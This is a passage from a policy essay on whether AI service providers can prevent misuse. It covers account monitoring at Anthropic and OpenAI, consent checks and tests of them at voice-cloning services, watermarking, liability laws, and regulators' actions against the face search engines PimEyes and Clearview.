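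Identity checks, which are meant to make it harder to profile strangers secretly, intrude in another way by asking customers for a passport and a picture of their face. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that an outside firm, Persona, holds the images and that Anthropic does not train models on them. Customers who fail can ask Anthropic to review their case. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details about a decision. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained that the verifier had accepted the documents but OpenAI still refused access to its advanced models without explanation. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. Even a check that works perfectly establishes only who someone is, so the consultant in Mali might well have passed.

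Resellers make account records much less useful, because the account belongs to the reseller and can mix together the work of many customers. One reseller that Anthropic discovered was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

Sometimes even the end user doesn't know which model is answering. Over ten days, the Chinese company Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One user whose requests Moonshot redirected was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks this user was probably linked to the Chinese military. Anthropic could ban the accounts that Moonshot used, but this user had no Claude account to ban.

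### Who should judge the purpose?

Account monitoring also lets a private company judge its customers' purposes. The company writes the rules, gathers the evidence and decides who broke the rules, sometimes without giving reasons. It may also have an interest in the outcome. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had covertly produced complaints about data centres raising electricity prices. It linked other banned accounts to a campaign falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI accepts that the debate about data centres is legitimate, and says it acted because people in China were posing as Americans. Its evidence may be sound, but it was judging campaigns against itself and its industry, and outsiders can examine only the evidence it published.

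The clues can also mislead. A Chinese dissident might write in simplified Chinese, use a VPN and ask about police surveillance. In the biology cases, Anthropic banned working scientists but said it was not claiming that they intended harm. They had evaded its regional restrictions, which gave it a simpler reason to ban them. The decision would be harder for a scientist in a country it serves.

However, leaving these decisions to the courts would protect few of the people whom such systems target. A court usually acts after the harm, when somebody brings a case, and the people whom the S2T project was sorting by political leaning probably had no idea. Losing an account is also a much milder penalty than a court can impose. Banned customers can often go to a competitor, which limits the harm of a mistaken ban but also helps stalkers.

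Companies can judge an account more reliably when it contains the forbidden work, as in the S2T project, than when they infer a purpose from someone's language or working hours. They could reduce the guesswork by prohibiting specific conduct, such as compiling profiles of private individuals without their consent, and by requiring direct evidence of it before a ban. Banned customers would also need an explanation and a way to appeal. An independent reviewer could check a sample of the decisions, including accounts the company investigated and left open, because readers can't tell from published reports of successful bans whether the company is too strict or too lenient.

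## Can voice-cloning services keep out people without consent?

Unlike PimEyes, a voice-cloning service can ask the person whose voice it will copy for consent, so it often doesn't need to guess the customer's purpose. Most people can say a sentence on request, and software can compare that recording with the voice sample to estimate whether the speaker is the same. If the service makes up a new sentence for each request, a recording from an old interview won't contain it.

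A consent check protects the person whose voice is cloned, but not the person who hears the clone. A man can consent to a clone of his own voice and then use it to lie to someone over the phone, and the person he calls has no part in the check.

### From a ticked box to a fresh sentence

The weakest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to copy the voice. Dishonest customers can tick it as easily as honest ones, so it barely helps the service tell them apart. It is mainly useful later, because a false declaration gives the company a simple reason to close the account.

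Some services require a live microphone recording instead of an uploaded file. This is meant to keep out old recordings, but by itself it doesn't show who is speaking.

A spoken statement of consent can establish more if the service checks both the words and the voice. Speech recognition compares the words with the required statement, and a second program compares the voice with the recordings the customer wants to clone. Without the voice comparison, the service can confirm that somebody agreed, but not that the voice's owner did.

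The strongest version uses a new sentence every time. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, describes a demonstration of this idea in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) and calls it a "voice consent gate". For each request, a language model writes two sentences. In the first, the speaker consents to cloning by a named model. The second is about something ordinary, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads both aloud, and the cloning model starts only if speech recognition finds that the spoken words match the text.

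The gate then uses that same recording as the sample for the clone, so it doesn't need to compare voices to check that the model is copying the person who consented. Cloning from older recordings would require a comparison, which Hugging Face suggests adding in future versions. It acknowledges that the gate isn't foolproof.

A commenter on the proposal noticed another benefit. Someone trying to trick you into recording your voice would have to ask you to say aloud that you consent to having it cloned, which is harder to pass off as a harmless favour.

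A live check also causes false refusals. People who have lost the ability to speak are among those who gain most from voice cloning, but a patient who has only old home videos of herself talking can't read out a new sentence, so she needs a person to look at her case. *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, a 2024 Proof News test of eight services, reports that Respeecher requires a signed agreement before it clones anyone's voice. Respeecher, which works mainly for film and games companies, warns that this may be costly, and a film studio can bear that cost more easily than a patient can.

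### The Consumer Reports assessment

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, its researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, read the companies' privacy policies and sent questions to the companies, not all of which replied. An NBC News story about the assessment, published by NBC Miami, lists the services' checks and prices.

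| Service | Consent check | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four companies, which only required users to tick a box, failed to take basic steps. NBC's story counts five services with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI, whose live recording check the researchers also got past without much trouble. Resemble AI told NBC News that its safeguards were "robust". The researchers found only Descript's check somewhat effective, and Proof News had got past it the year before, along with a similar one at Veed.

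This small test shows that checks can fail, but not how often. The missing failure rate hardly matters for the four services that relied on a ticked box. They had no technical check, so anyone willing to make a false declaration could clone a voice.

The services also knew little about their customers. Claburn reports in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address. Consumer Reports wanted companies to collect payment card details and consider having staff supervise cloning. It also recommended watermarks and unique spoken statements of consent, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

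Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, dismissed Proof News's result as "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone set on harm could already have cloned the voice at a less careful service and would have no reason to use Veed. He was defending his own product, but he was right that such people can go elsewhere. As long as most services only require users to tick a consent box, one company's good check mainly protects its own reputation.

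### What the companies have changed

There is little public evidence that voice-cloning services have stopped relying on ticked boxes to confirm consent. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed to ask how each company verified consent, and how many non-consensual clones it had caught before and after creating them (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Her letters' description of the market still relied on the tests from 2024 and 2025.

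ElevenLabs replied through the press that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find violations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Neither measure involves asking ordinary people whether they agreed to have their voices cloned. Lovo, Speechify and Veed did not immediately comment.

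In 2025 Speechify had only the box, but by July 2026 it also asked for somebody to read a script aloud. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested the new version with law students from UCLA. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the script-reading step does not verify what it appears to verify. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had given Speechify no licence. They then had cloned and ready-made voices read the scripts of known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and no filter stopped them.

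These allegations come from one side, but Speechify could repeat the tests and publish the results if it disagreed. The group submitted the complaint to the FTC and state attorneys general (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

The complaint calls the script-reading step deceptive because people would take it for real protection. A cautious company might conclude that a weak check is legally riskier than no check, much as Prodigy's screening of its message boards once increased its legal risk. The complaint reduces the incentive to drop the check by also calling the ticked box unfair and deceptive.

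### Two systems from October 2026

Companies that publish technical reports on their voice models now tend to mention consent, though they measure it much less carefully than sound quality. *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev et al., 2026) describes a model that makes speech for videos of talking people. HeyGen requires "verified consent" from the person whose voice it clones and lets that person have the voice removed later. The report describes several listening studies, including one in which 43 volunteers rated videos of their own digital doubles, but it gives no figures for how often the consent check lets the wrong person through.

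*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) does give figures. It comes from PatientDesk AI, which sells Turkish speech for telephone assistants and narration. The company makes its "professional" clones from one to five minutes of someone's speech and requires the voice's owner to be present. The owner has 15 minutes to read out a sentence picked at random from about three million. Speech recognition checks that the words are right. Another program turns the reading and the uploaded recordings into lists of numbers that describe the voice, and accepts the reading only if the lists are similar enough.

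In a test with 13 consenting speakers, the voice comparison rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostors. The 0.5% figure is uncertain because the test had only 84 genuine pairs of recordings. One wrong rejection would have been 1.2%, so 0.5% must be an estimate rather than a count. Even if the comparison had rejected none of the 84, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

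The figure for impostors comes from 2,460 comparisons between two different people's voices, of which about 11, or one in 220, must have passed. The test measures how often one person's voice happens to pass for another's, not how well the check resists someone trying to defeat it. PatientDesk has taken steps to stop people from using its own service to defeat the check, but it has no such control over other companies' services.

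The same company offers "instant" clones, made from between 3 and 30 seconds of speech, with no live check. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse" and plan to add live verification for instant clones too. They require it for professional clones because those reproduce a voice more closely. In their tests, professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the speaker and instant clones about 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match.

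ElevenLabs had made the same distinction in 2024, when it required a spoken verification step for its $99 professional plan but only a ticked box for the $5 plan that Proof News tested. A quick clone may well be good enough for a telephone impersonator, who only has to convince a frightened parent for a few minutes over a poor line. A check that covers only the expensive product therefore misses many of the people it should stop, although it would make sense if the danger rose with the quality of the clone.

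### Voices that nobody may clone

A service can also keep a list of voices it will refuse to clone and compare each new sample with the list. This resembles a copier's check for banknotes more than a consent check, because the service knows in advance what to look for. In 2024 ElevenLabs' list of "no-go voices" covered only candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. Veed said it had recently begun to block well-known politicians and celebrities automatically. ElevenLabs' 2026 statement refers to celebrities and public figures generally, which suggests its list has grown.

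It is harder to tell whether the lists work. Hassan asked ElevenLabs for its success rate, the number of attempts it had stopped during cloning, and the number it had missed. The company's statement to Axios included none of these figures. Testers from the Consumer Federation of America used Speechify to clone Joe Biden's voice and have it repeat the message from a fake 2024 robocall. PatientDesk has no policy specific to public figures, only a general requirement of consent.

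Even a perfect list would protect only people the company considers famous. It would also block some legitimate uses, such as a documentary made with permission from a politician's family, unless someone at the company could make exceptions.

Licensed voices can also be used in ways their owners didn't agree to. Speechify offers the voices of Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow with their consent, but according to the complaint, users can make celebrity voices say almost anything. Agreeing to have one's voice read articles aloud doesn't mean agreeing to have it ask strangers for their card details, and a consent check made only when the service creates the voice can't distinguish between these uses.

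### Watermarks and tracing

A watermark is a pattern hidden in generated speech that listeners can't hear but a detector can find. It doesn't prevent voice cloning, but it might help a bank or phone company refuse cloned speech, or help the police trace a recording. HeyGen adds a watermark using a published method called AudioSeal. *HeyGen Voice* doesn't report how often the detector finds the watermark, or whether it survives a phone call, which removes much of the sound. PatientDesk doesn't yet use watermarks. It attaches a label to each file it sends that identifies the speech as artificial to the customer's software, but not to the person on the other end of the phone.

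A company can also train a classifier to recognise its own voices without a watermark. When Proof News gave ElevenLabs' public classifier a clip made with ElevenLabs, it returned 98% certainty that the clip was the company's. The classifier was right, but the 98% is its confidence about one clip and doesn't measure how often it is right. A negative result would not rule out a synthetic voice from another company. Biometric Update reports that ElevenLabs has since worked with Reality Defender, whose software looks for synthetic speech from any source.

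People need help recognising cloned voices. Hassan's letters quote a 2025 study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid that found people "poorly equipped" to do so. But most people don't record calls, so a parent who has just sent bail money after such a call usually has no clip to test.

Even when there is a clip, a classifier identifies only the service. The company must then work out which customer made it, and if it asked only for a name and an email address, both may be false. A payment gives investigators more information for tracing the customer, but in the 2025 assessment, only ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged for a clone.

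### Which harms would a consent check reach?

Cloning an unwilling person's voice through a commercial service is only one way synthetic speech causes harm. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, tried to map the rest. They searched four collections of incident reports, including one run by the FTC and one by the FBI, and found 734 possible cases. They read each one and kept the 569 that involved a particular victim or group. They also gathered 2,221 Reddit posts and comments and 1,067 reports from 187 people, about half of them voice actors.

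Members of the general public were the victims in 235 of the 569 incidents, high-profile people such as politicians in 150, celebrities in 112 and voice actors in 61. These add up to 558, and some voice actors also count as celebrities, so the figures are approximate. They still suggest that a list of famous voices would miss a large part of the problem, probably larger than the figures show, because impersonations of famous people are more likely to be reported than impersonations of ordinary people.

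Consent checks are meant to prevent some of the incidents, in which the people imitated would not have read out a consent statement. Harassers used ElevenLabs to imitate voice actors reading out racist abuse and personal information, including home addresses. In Maryland, police arrested a school's athletic director for allegedly cloning the principal's voice to fake a recording of him making racist and antisemitic remarks.

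Voice actors often face a different problem, because the company that makes the clone may already hold their recordings. Two actors are suing Lovo, alleging that it misled them into supplying samples for a limited project and then sold clones of their voices. A Scottish actor, Gayanne Potter, alleges that the train operator ScotRail used an artificial voice based on hers without proper consent. A company's consent checks on its customers do not stop the company itself from misusing recordings. The actor's protection then depends on what her contract allowed and whether she can afford to enforce it.

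Many scams don't clone anyone's voice. Hassan's letters describe callers who use artificial voices to pose as bank staff, officials or romantic partners. The victim has never heard the real person, so any plausible voice will do, and ElevenLabs offers thousands of ready-made ones, including a "flirty" range. Consent checks don't help with these voices because they belong to nobody. Refusing to read scam scripts aloud would be more useful, and is one of the safeguards Consumer Reports recommended.

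Nobody knows how the losses divide between these kinds of fraud. According to Axios, the FBI counted $893 million lost to AI-related scams in 2025, but that covers every use of AI. NBC reports that there is little research on how often phone scammers use AI, and that callers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. In one case from Hassan's letters, three New Hampshire families lost around $20,000, and victims said that AI had imitated a relative. They may well be right, but strangers crying on the phone have also fooled people without AI.

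The study's most awkward gap is that the technology used was unknown in most of the incidents. Sharma and colleagues therefore can't say what share of the clones came from commercial services, which is the share that any consent check adopted by those services would cover.

### Open-weight voice models

Open-weight models limit that coverage, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the consent check. Hugging Face's gate helps developers who want to ask for consent, but it can't force others to ask, because it is code that people can copy and change.

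Openly available voice-cloning models are good. *HeyGen Voice* states that the leading commercial and open systems differ by fractions of a percent in how accurately they read text aloud. That measures whether the words are clear, and hosted services may still sound more natural. Alania-2 was developed from an open-weight model, VoxCPM2, which supports 30 languages and generated most of Alania-2's training speech. PatientDesk also trained VoxCPM2 further on Turkish, and that version did better than Alania-2 at the difficult task of generating Turkish speech in the voice of someone recorded in English, scoring 0.64 for similarity to the speaker against Alania-2's 0.41. PatientDesk chose Alania-2 because it was cheaper to run. PatientDesk has not released Alania-2's files, so customers still have to go through the company's checks.

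People can also keep using an open-weight model after its developer shuts down, when a regulator can no longer ask the company to add a consent check. In 2024, Proof News reported that Coqui AI, which built one of the tools Proof News tested, appeared to be shutting down. Two years later, Sharma and colleagues still listed Coqui's software among the libraries people often use to generate voices at home.

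Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, concedes that open-source tools complicate matters but thinks it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. A consent check, like a hosted language model's refusal, can stop people who wouldn't install a model themselves.

The benefit of a consent check depends heavily on how many services use one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to clone someone without consent, that 80 of them start with a commercial service, and that a good check stops nine out of ten of those. If free services without a check remain, and 90% of the blocked users move to one, the check prevents only about 7 of the 100 clones. If every commercial service has the check, and only 30% of the blocked users are willing to install an open-weight model, it prevents about 50. In March 2025 the market looked much more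 like the first case, so the companies without a good check were the immediate obstacle, and open-weight models would have become the main limit only after those companies added one.

The 50 who give up would mostly be amateurs. Hassan's letters quote researchers at NCC Group, a security company, who found that even people with "limited technical and financial means" can clone voices in real time. An organised fraud gang has greater means and can call thousands of people. Consent checks are therefore likely to prevent more harassment and workplace revenge than organised fraud. Switching is also getting easier. Gradient Flow expected cloning models to run directly on phones, and once an app makes installation easy, the share of people willing to switch will rise.

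### Making toolmakers liable

A company that profits from each clone has limited reason to add a check that sends customers to rivals. A law that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage. Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) points out that no US federal law specifically forbids making an AI copy of someone's voice without their consent. The FTC has banned impersonating businesses and government officials, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asks the agency to resume work on a rule covering the impersonation of individuals.

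Tennessee has gone further with its ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says it protects everyday users as well as artists from strangers who clone their voices for profit. The Act also allows lawsuits against those who supply a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation.

The words "primary purpose" would cover a website that offered only unauthorised celebrity voices. They fit a general cloning service less well, since the company can point to the audiobooks and dubbed videos its customers make. The Consumer Federation of America nevertheless alleges that Speechify breaks the ELVIS Act, along with laws on digital forgery in Pennsylvania and Washington State. If a court agreed, a toolmaker could be liable for a harmless component because it failed to check how people used it.

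At the federal level, the complaint relies on an older law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. This test suits voice cloning because the person whose voice is copied needn't be a customer and can't avoid the harm by choosing a more careful company. Speechify might answer that Section 230, the 1996 statute that reversed the Prodigy decision, protects online services from liability for what their users publish. The complaint argues that Speechify's own software generates the cloned speech, so the company is at least partly its creator. This would distinguish cloning services from a search engine like PimEyes, which says it only points to other people's pages.

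The NO FAKES bill would create a national rule. Sharma and colleagues explain that it defines a "digital replica" of a person's voice or appearance and could make companies liable for using or hosting one without consent. VoxBooster's *Voice Cloning Lawsuit 2026*, a software seller's summary, says that the bill had bipartisan support in the Senate but faced resistance in the House, and had not passed by mid-2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

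Liability could be enforced against most of the services in the 2025 assessment, though not against a gang running a downloaded model abroad. The precaution it would require of these services is modest. PatientDesk already runs a live check for its professional clones, and in a live test it rejected the wrong speaker within three seconds.

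## Can a face search engine be made to refuse?

A face search engine could check consent much like a voice-cloning service. It could take a live picture of the customer and run the search only if the uploaded photo showed the same face. PimEyes already forbids customers to search for anyone but themselves, so the check would mostly turn away people who were breaking its rules. PimEyes doesn't make this check. Koever (2026) describes in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces") how a customer uploads a photo, ticks a few boxes and gets results within seconds.

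### How a photo leads to a name

Lewandowski (2025), in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, an expert report for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, explains how face search engines work. A program called a crawler starts with a list of web addresses, downloads each page, follows its links and copies its pictures. Another program turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw. The index stores each template with the address of the page where the picture appeared. When a customer uploads a photo, the engine makes a template from it, compares that template with those in the index and lists the closest matches first.

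The engine ranks faces by similarity, so it can return the wrong person, and a larger index makes this more likely. If it wrongly matched one pair of faces in ten million (an invented figure), a search through three billion faces would return about 300 strangers. Michigan Public (2023) shows one example of PimEyes results that include someone unconnected with the search. A stalker or an angry crowd could target a person who merely looks like the one in the photo.

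Ordinary image search is much worse than PimEyes at finding people. Google and Bing rely mainly on the text around a picture and on simple features such as outlines and colours. When Lewandowski gave them a black-and-white portrait, they returned black-and-white portraits of other people. PimEyes can find the same person with a different haircut, pose or name. It became well known in Germany after journalists used it to find pictures of Daniela Klette, a former member of the far-left Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for decades.

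In I-XRAY, the face search made a stranger identifiable, because the language model needed web pages to read and the people-search site needed a name. Anyone who wants to identify strangers by face has to use a similar search engine, whichever camera and language model they choose, so a refusal at this step would cover many such pipelines.

The engine also can't work without an index. Lewandowski considers alternatives, such as searching the live web for each photo, and finds none practical, because a customer could wait years for an answer. The operator can therefore refuse at two points, by leaving a face out of the index or by rejecting a search. A regulator can also act against the index, without having to judge why each customer is searching.

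The weakness of this choke point is that several companies can build an index. According to Lewandowski, only Google, Microsoft, Yandex and Baidu have nearly complete copies of the web, but a useful face search engine needs far less. Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes in 2017. It had 900 million pictures of people by 2020 and nearly three billion faces by 2023, according to *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children's faces* (Arntz, 2023). A rival, FaceCheck.ID, invites customers to "find anyone online" and doesn't claim that they are searching for themselves. Some customers have good reasons to search for others, such as checking whether an online date is using somebody else's photos.

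### What PimEyes refuses

The rule that customers may search only for themselves depends on their honesty. Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, called it an "honor system" in a letter to the company. The company also sells far more searches than the rule would require. Koever found that German customers could pay €32.90 a month to search for up to 75 faces a day, though a customer who obeyed the rule would have only one face to look for. Gobronidze, the owner, defends the service partly by pointing out that it has helped to find trafficking victims and document war crimes in Ukraine, which are good uses but also involve searching for other people.

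Anyone can opt out of PimEyes's results, as Joseph Cox had done before I-XRAY failed to identify him. The applicant sends a photo and a copy of an identity document with most of the details hidden. PimEyes has a sensible reason for asking, since without proof of identity one person could remove another's pictures. But as Blackburn pointed out, it doesn't require the same proof from people who search.

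The instructions have also been confusing. The Cook County State's Attorney found that PimEyes told applicants on one page to leave their name visible on the document, but told them in its privacy policy to hide everything except the photo. Prosecutors advised people to hide the name. PimEyes says it doesn't keep what applicants send, but outsiders can't verify this. Trusting such a company carries a risk. In August 2026, a researcher found an exposed database of 9 million images belonging to ClarityCheck, another people-finder service, as Arntz (2026) reports in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service*.

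The opt-out doesn't always work. In 2022 Cher Scarlett said hers had failed, and the New York Times searched again and still found explicit photos of her, according to CPO Magazine. The free forms were hard to find at the time, and the site steered people towards plans costing $89.99 to $299.99 a month. A later applicant, quoted in Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?*, received an email saying she might need to repeat the process with more photos. Privacy experts in the same article still thought opting out was worthwhile. Anyone who does so has to apply to FaceCheck.ID separately.

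In October 2023 PimEyes began to block searches for children's faces. The engine estimates age from the picture, which is less reliable than detecting the circles on a banknote. Gobronidze said the block worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers, and that the company was still improving it. Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces* recounts that the New York Times tried it on a photo of the Olsen twins as child actors. PimEyes refused to search for one twin but returned dozens of childhood photos of the other. The block also stops parents from checking whether someone has posted pictures of their child, and it doesn't remove children from the index.

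PimEyes also closes accounts, as it did with the I-XRAY students'. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing* quotes a letter from Gobronidze to Blackburn. Gobronidze wrote that from January to the start of November 2025, the company blocked 6,998 accounts for breaking its terms and stopped 7,414 searches as customers attempted them. If customers were still making about 118,000 searches a day, the figure Arntz gives for 2023, PimEyes stopped roughly one search in 5,000.

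That rate is little evidence of how many harmful searches PimEyes caught. Its systems check for signs such as automated use and coordinated misuse, so they are better at catching someone who copies results in bulk than a man who searches for one woman. Gobronidze also reported, as a strength, that the company had detected 99.92% of its 14,424 enforcement cases itself. The person in the photo can't complain about a search she doesn't learn about, and reports from outside led to only about a dozen of those cases in ten months.

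PimEyes also refuses to search by name. This stops a customer from typing in a woman's name and getting every picture of her, though the customer might find a photo of her with an ordinary search engine and upload that. It doesn't stop someone who starts with a face and wants a name, as the users of I-XRAY did.

### Does it matter that PimEyes returns only links?

Blackburn first wrote to Gobronidze on 17 September 2025. She was worried about activists who, according to Politico, had used PimEyes to help name at least 20 officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Biometric Update could not find an independently verified case of anyone identifying an officer this way.

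Gobronidze replied within a week with an eight-page letter. He wrote that PimEyes compares images with images, attaches no names to them, links only to pages that are already public, and is "not biometric facial recognition". But on its home page, the company calls PimEyes an "advanced face recognition search engine". Lewandowski's account, in which the engine measures each face and compares the measurements, fits that description better than it fits the letter.

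Blackburn rejected the distinction between matching photos and matching faces as "semantic rather than substantive". She wrote that PimEyes "discovers, recovers, concentrates, and links information once scattered". In her second letter (2025), she called compliance with the law "an insufficient defense".

Gobronidze is right that PimEyes doesn't store names, but I-XRAY got them from PimEyes' links automatically. In 2020 a customer had to read the linked pages to find a name. Software can now do that in seconds at almost no cost, so a list of links to somebody's pictures is nearly as revealing as a name.

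His better argument was that the information would still be there without PimEyes. He told Biometric Update that anyone with a photo could still identify the person through data brokers, social media and public archives. But a data broker's search box accepts a name, an address or a phone number, and a stranger's photo contains none of them. The argument therefore depends on the existence of rival face search engines such as FaceCheck.ID.

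Blackburn also asked whether PimEyes could flag photos that show police uniforms or insignia. That might be easier than checking consent, because a badge is visible. But it would also stop a journalist from identifying an officer who had beaten a protester. Gobronidze warned that automatic suppression would be "noisy" and could censor reporting in the public interest. He offered to remove links immediately, for a limited time, if a law enforcement agency made a verified request. An officer would then get faster protection than Scarlett did, although officers exercise public power and she was a private person with explicit photos online.

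### Companies that held face search back

Michigan Public reports that Google had face search technology long before PimEyes existed and chose not to release it. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then decided to stop.

Facebook used face recognition to suggest the names of friends in users' photos. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules. It had also just paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Blind users lost a useful feature, because automatic photo descriptions could no longer include their friends' names. The shutdown didn't stop the company, now called Meta, from later developing NameTag, a face recognition feature for its glasses.

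Google and Facebook could afford to refuse because neither depended on face searches for its income. Their refusals left the market to PimEyes, a much smaller company that sells little besides face searches. PimEyes is an inferior substitute for what either could have offered. Google already had more than ten billion pictures in its image search in 2010, over three times as many as PimEyes had faces in 2023. Facebook's face templates were linked to named accounts, so a public search of them could have identified a stranger directly. The large companies' refusals probably explain some of I-XRAY's failures to identify people.

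Clearview AI instead restricts who may search. It has an index of more than 60 billion images and once had private customers, including the department store Macy's. Plaintiffs say it also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and accepted a permanent court order that bars it from giving private parties access unless it complies with the Illinois law. Its customers have been government agencies and their contractors since 2022 or earlier, according to Judge Hamilton (2026) in *In re Clearview AI*.

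A company can check whether a customer is a police force much more easily than whether a stranger agreed to a search. Clearview's restriction therefore keeps out nearly all stalkers, who can't get round it by lying about a photo. But it doesn't stop an officer from looking up a former girlfriend through an authorised account, or protect people from the agencies themselves. In *clearview*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick list ICE among the paying customers. An immigrant may fear ICE far more than a stranger with smart glasses.

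### The Hamburg complaint against PimEyes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids companies from using biometric data to identify people unless those people have consented or one of a few other exceptions applies. It also covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. In July 2020 Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, complained about PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority.

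The authority closed the case in November 2025. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considered the company's practices illegal and thought PimEyes should have answered Marx's request to see and delete his data. But it only sent an "information letter", on the grounds that PimEyes operated from Dubai and didn't respond to enquiries. During the five years of the case, the company had also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, which the authority apparently never checked.

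The timing was awkward for both sides. Gobronidze, the owner of PimEyes, had told Senator Blackburn that European regulators had examined PimEyes and found no violations, but the Hamburg authority came to the opposite view in the same month as his last letter to her. PimEyes supposedly didn't respond to enquiries, yet Gobronidze was sending the American senator long replies within days.

*No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026) reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, announced a lawsuit against the authority on 30 April 2026, with Marx as the claimant and the Chaos Computer Club in support. They argue that the authority could freeze the company's funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against Gobronidze personally. If they win, the authority will have to reconsider the complaint, but the court won't order PimEyes to do anything.

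The authority gave up without issuing an order, and it had some reason to be reluctant, since an order that nobody obeys costs public money and helps nobody. But a European bank or hosting company has little reason to drop a customer over an information letter, and would have a much better one if a regulator had formally prohibited the service. If regulators give up when a company doesn't respond, any company can avoid enforcement by moving abroad and ignoring their letters. PimEyes is still on sale in Germany, although another German regulator, in Baden-Württemberg, has also investigated it, according to MLex's *Facial-recognition company PimEyes investigated by German data watchdog*.

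### European fines on Clearview

Regulators have gone much further against Clearview. They have fined it more than €100 million in total, as Vlačihová recounts in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), but have had great difficulty enforcing the fines.

| Authority | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2021 | No fine, but a finding that the GDPR applied | Clearview kept operating |
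| Italy, 2022 | €20 million and an order to delete data | Unpaid in 2025, with the data still on Clearview's servers |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million and an order to delete data | The authority failed to deliver the decision to Clearview |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million and an order to delete data | Still in the courts in October 2026 |
| France, 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for not showing compliance |
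| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator began considering action against the directors personally |

Delivering the legal papers to Clearview was difficult in more than one country. Foreign companies that fall under the GDPR must appoint a representative in the EU, and Clearview hasn't done so. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that in 2025, three years after the Italian fine, an Italian commissioner was still working with American authorities to notify the company. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The managers might find a prosecutor harder to ignore when they travel.

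A regulator can also act against customers in its jurisdiction. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police authority for using Clearview. This works well for a service that sells to police forces, which are easy to find and can pay a fine, but it would not work against thousands of individuals with PimEyes subscriptions.

The British case could matter most for pipelines, because it concerns how far a supplier is responsible for what its customers do. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had no power over Clearview. The company had argued that its customers were foreign government bodies and their contractors, and that British privacy law did not cover their law enforcement and security work. An appeal tribunal set that ruling aside in October 2025 and accepted three of the regulator's four arguments, according to the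 ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The appeal tribunal found that the law covers Clearview even if the police do the monitoring, because Clearview's work in building and running the database is so closely connected with that monitoring. According to Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioners Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025), this extends data protection law to companies whose services make their customers' monitoring possible. If the tribunal's reasoning stands, it will weaken the claim that a search engine only supplies links and somebody else does the identifying.

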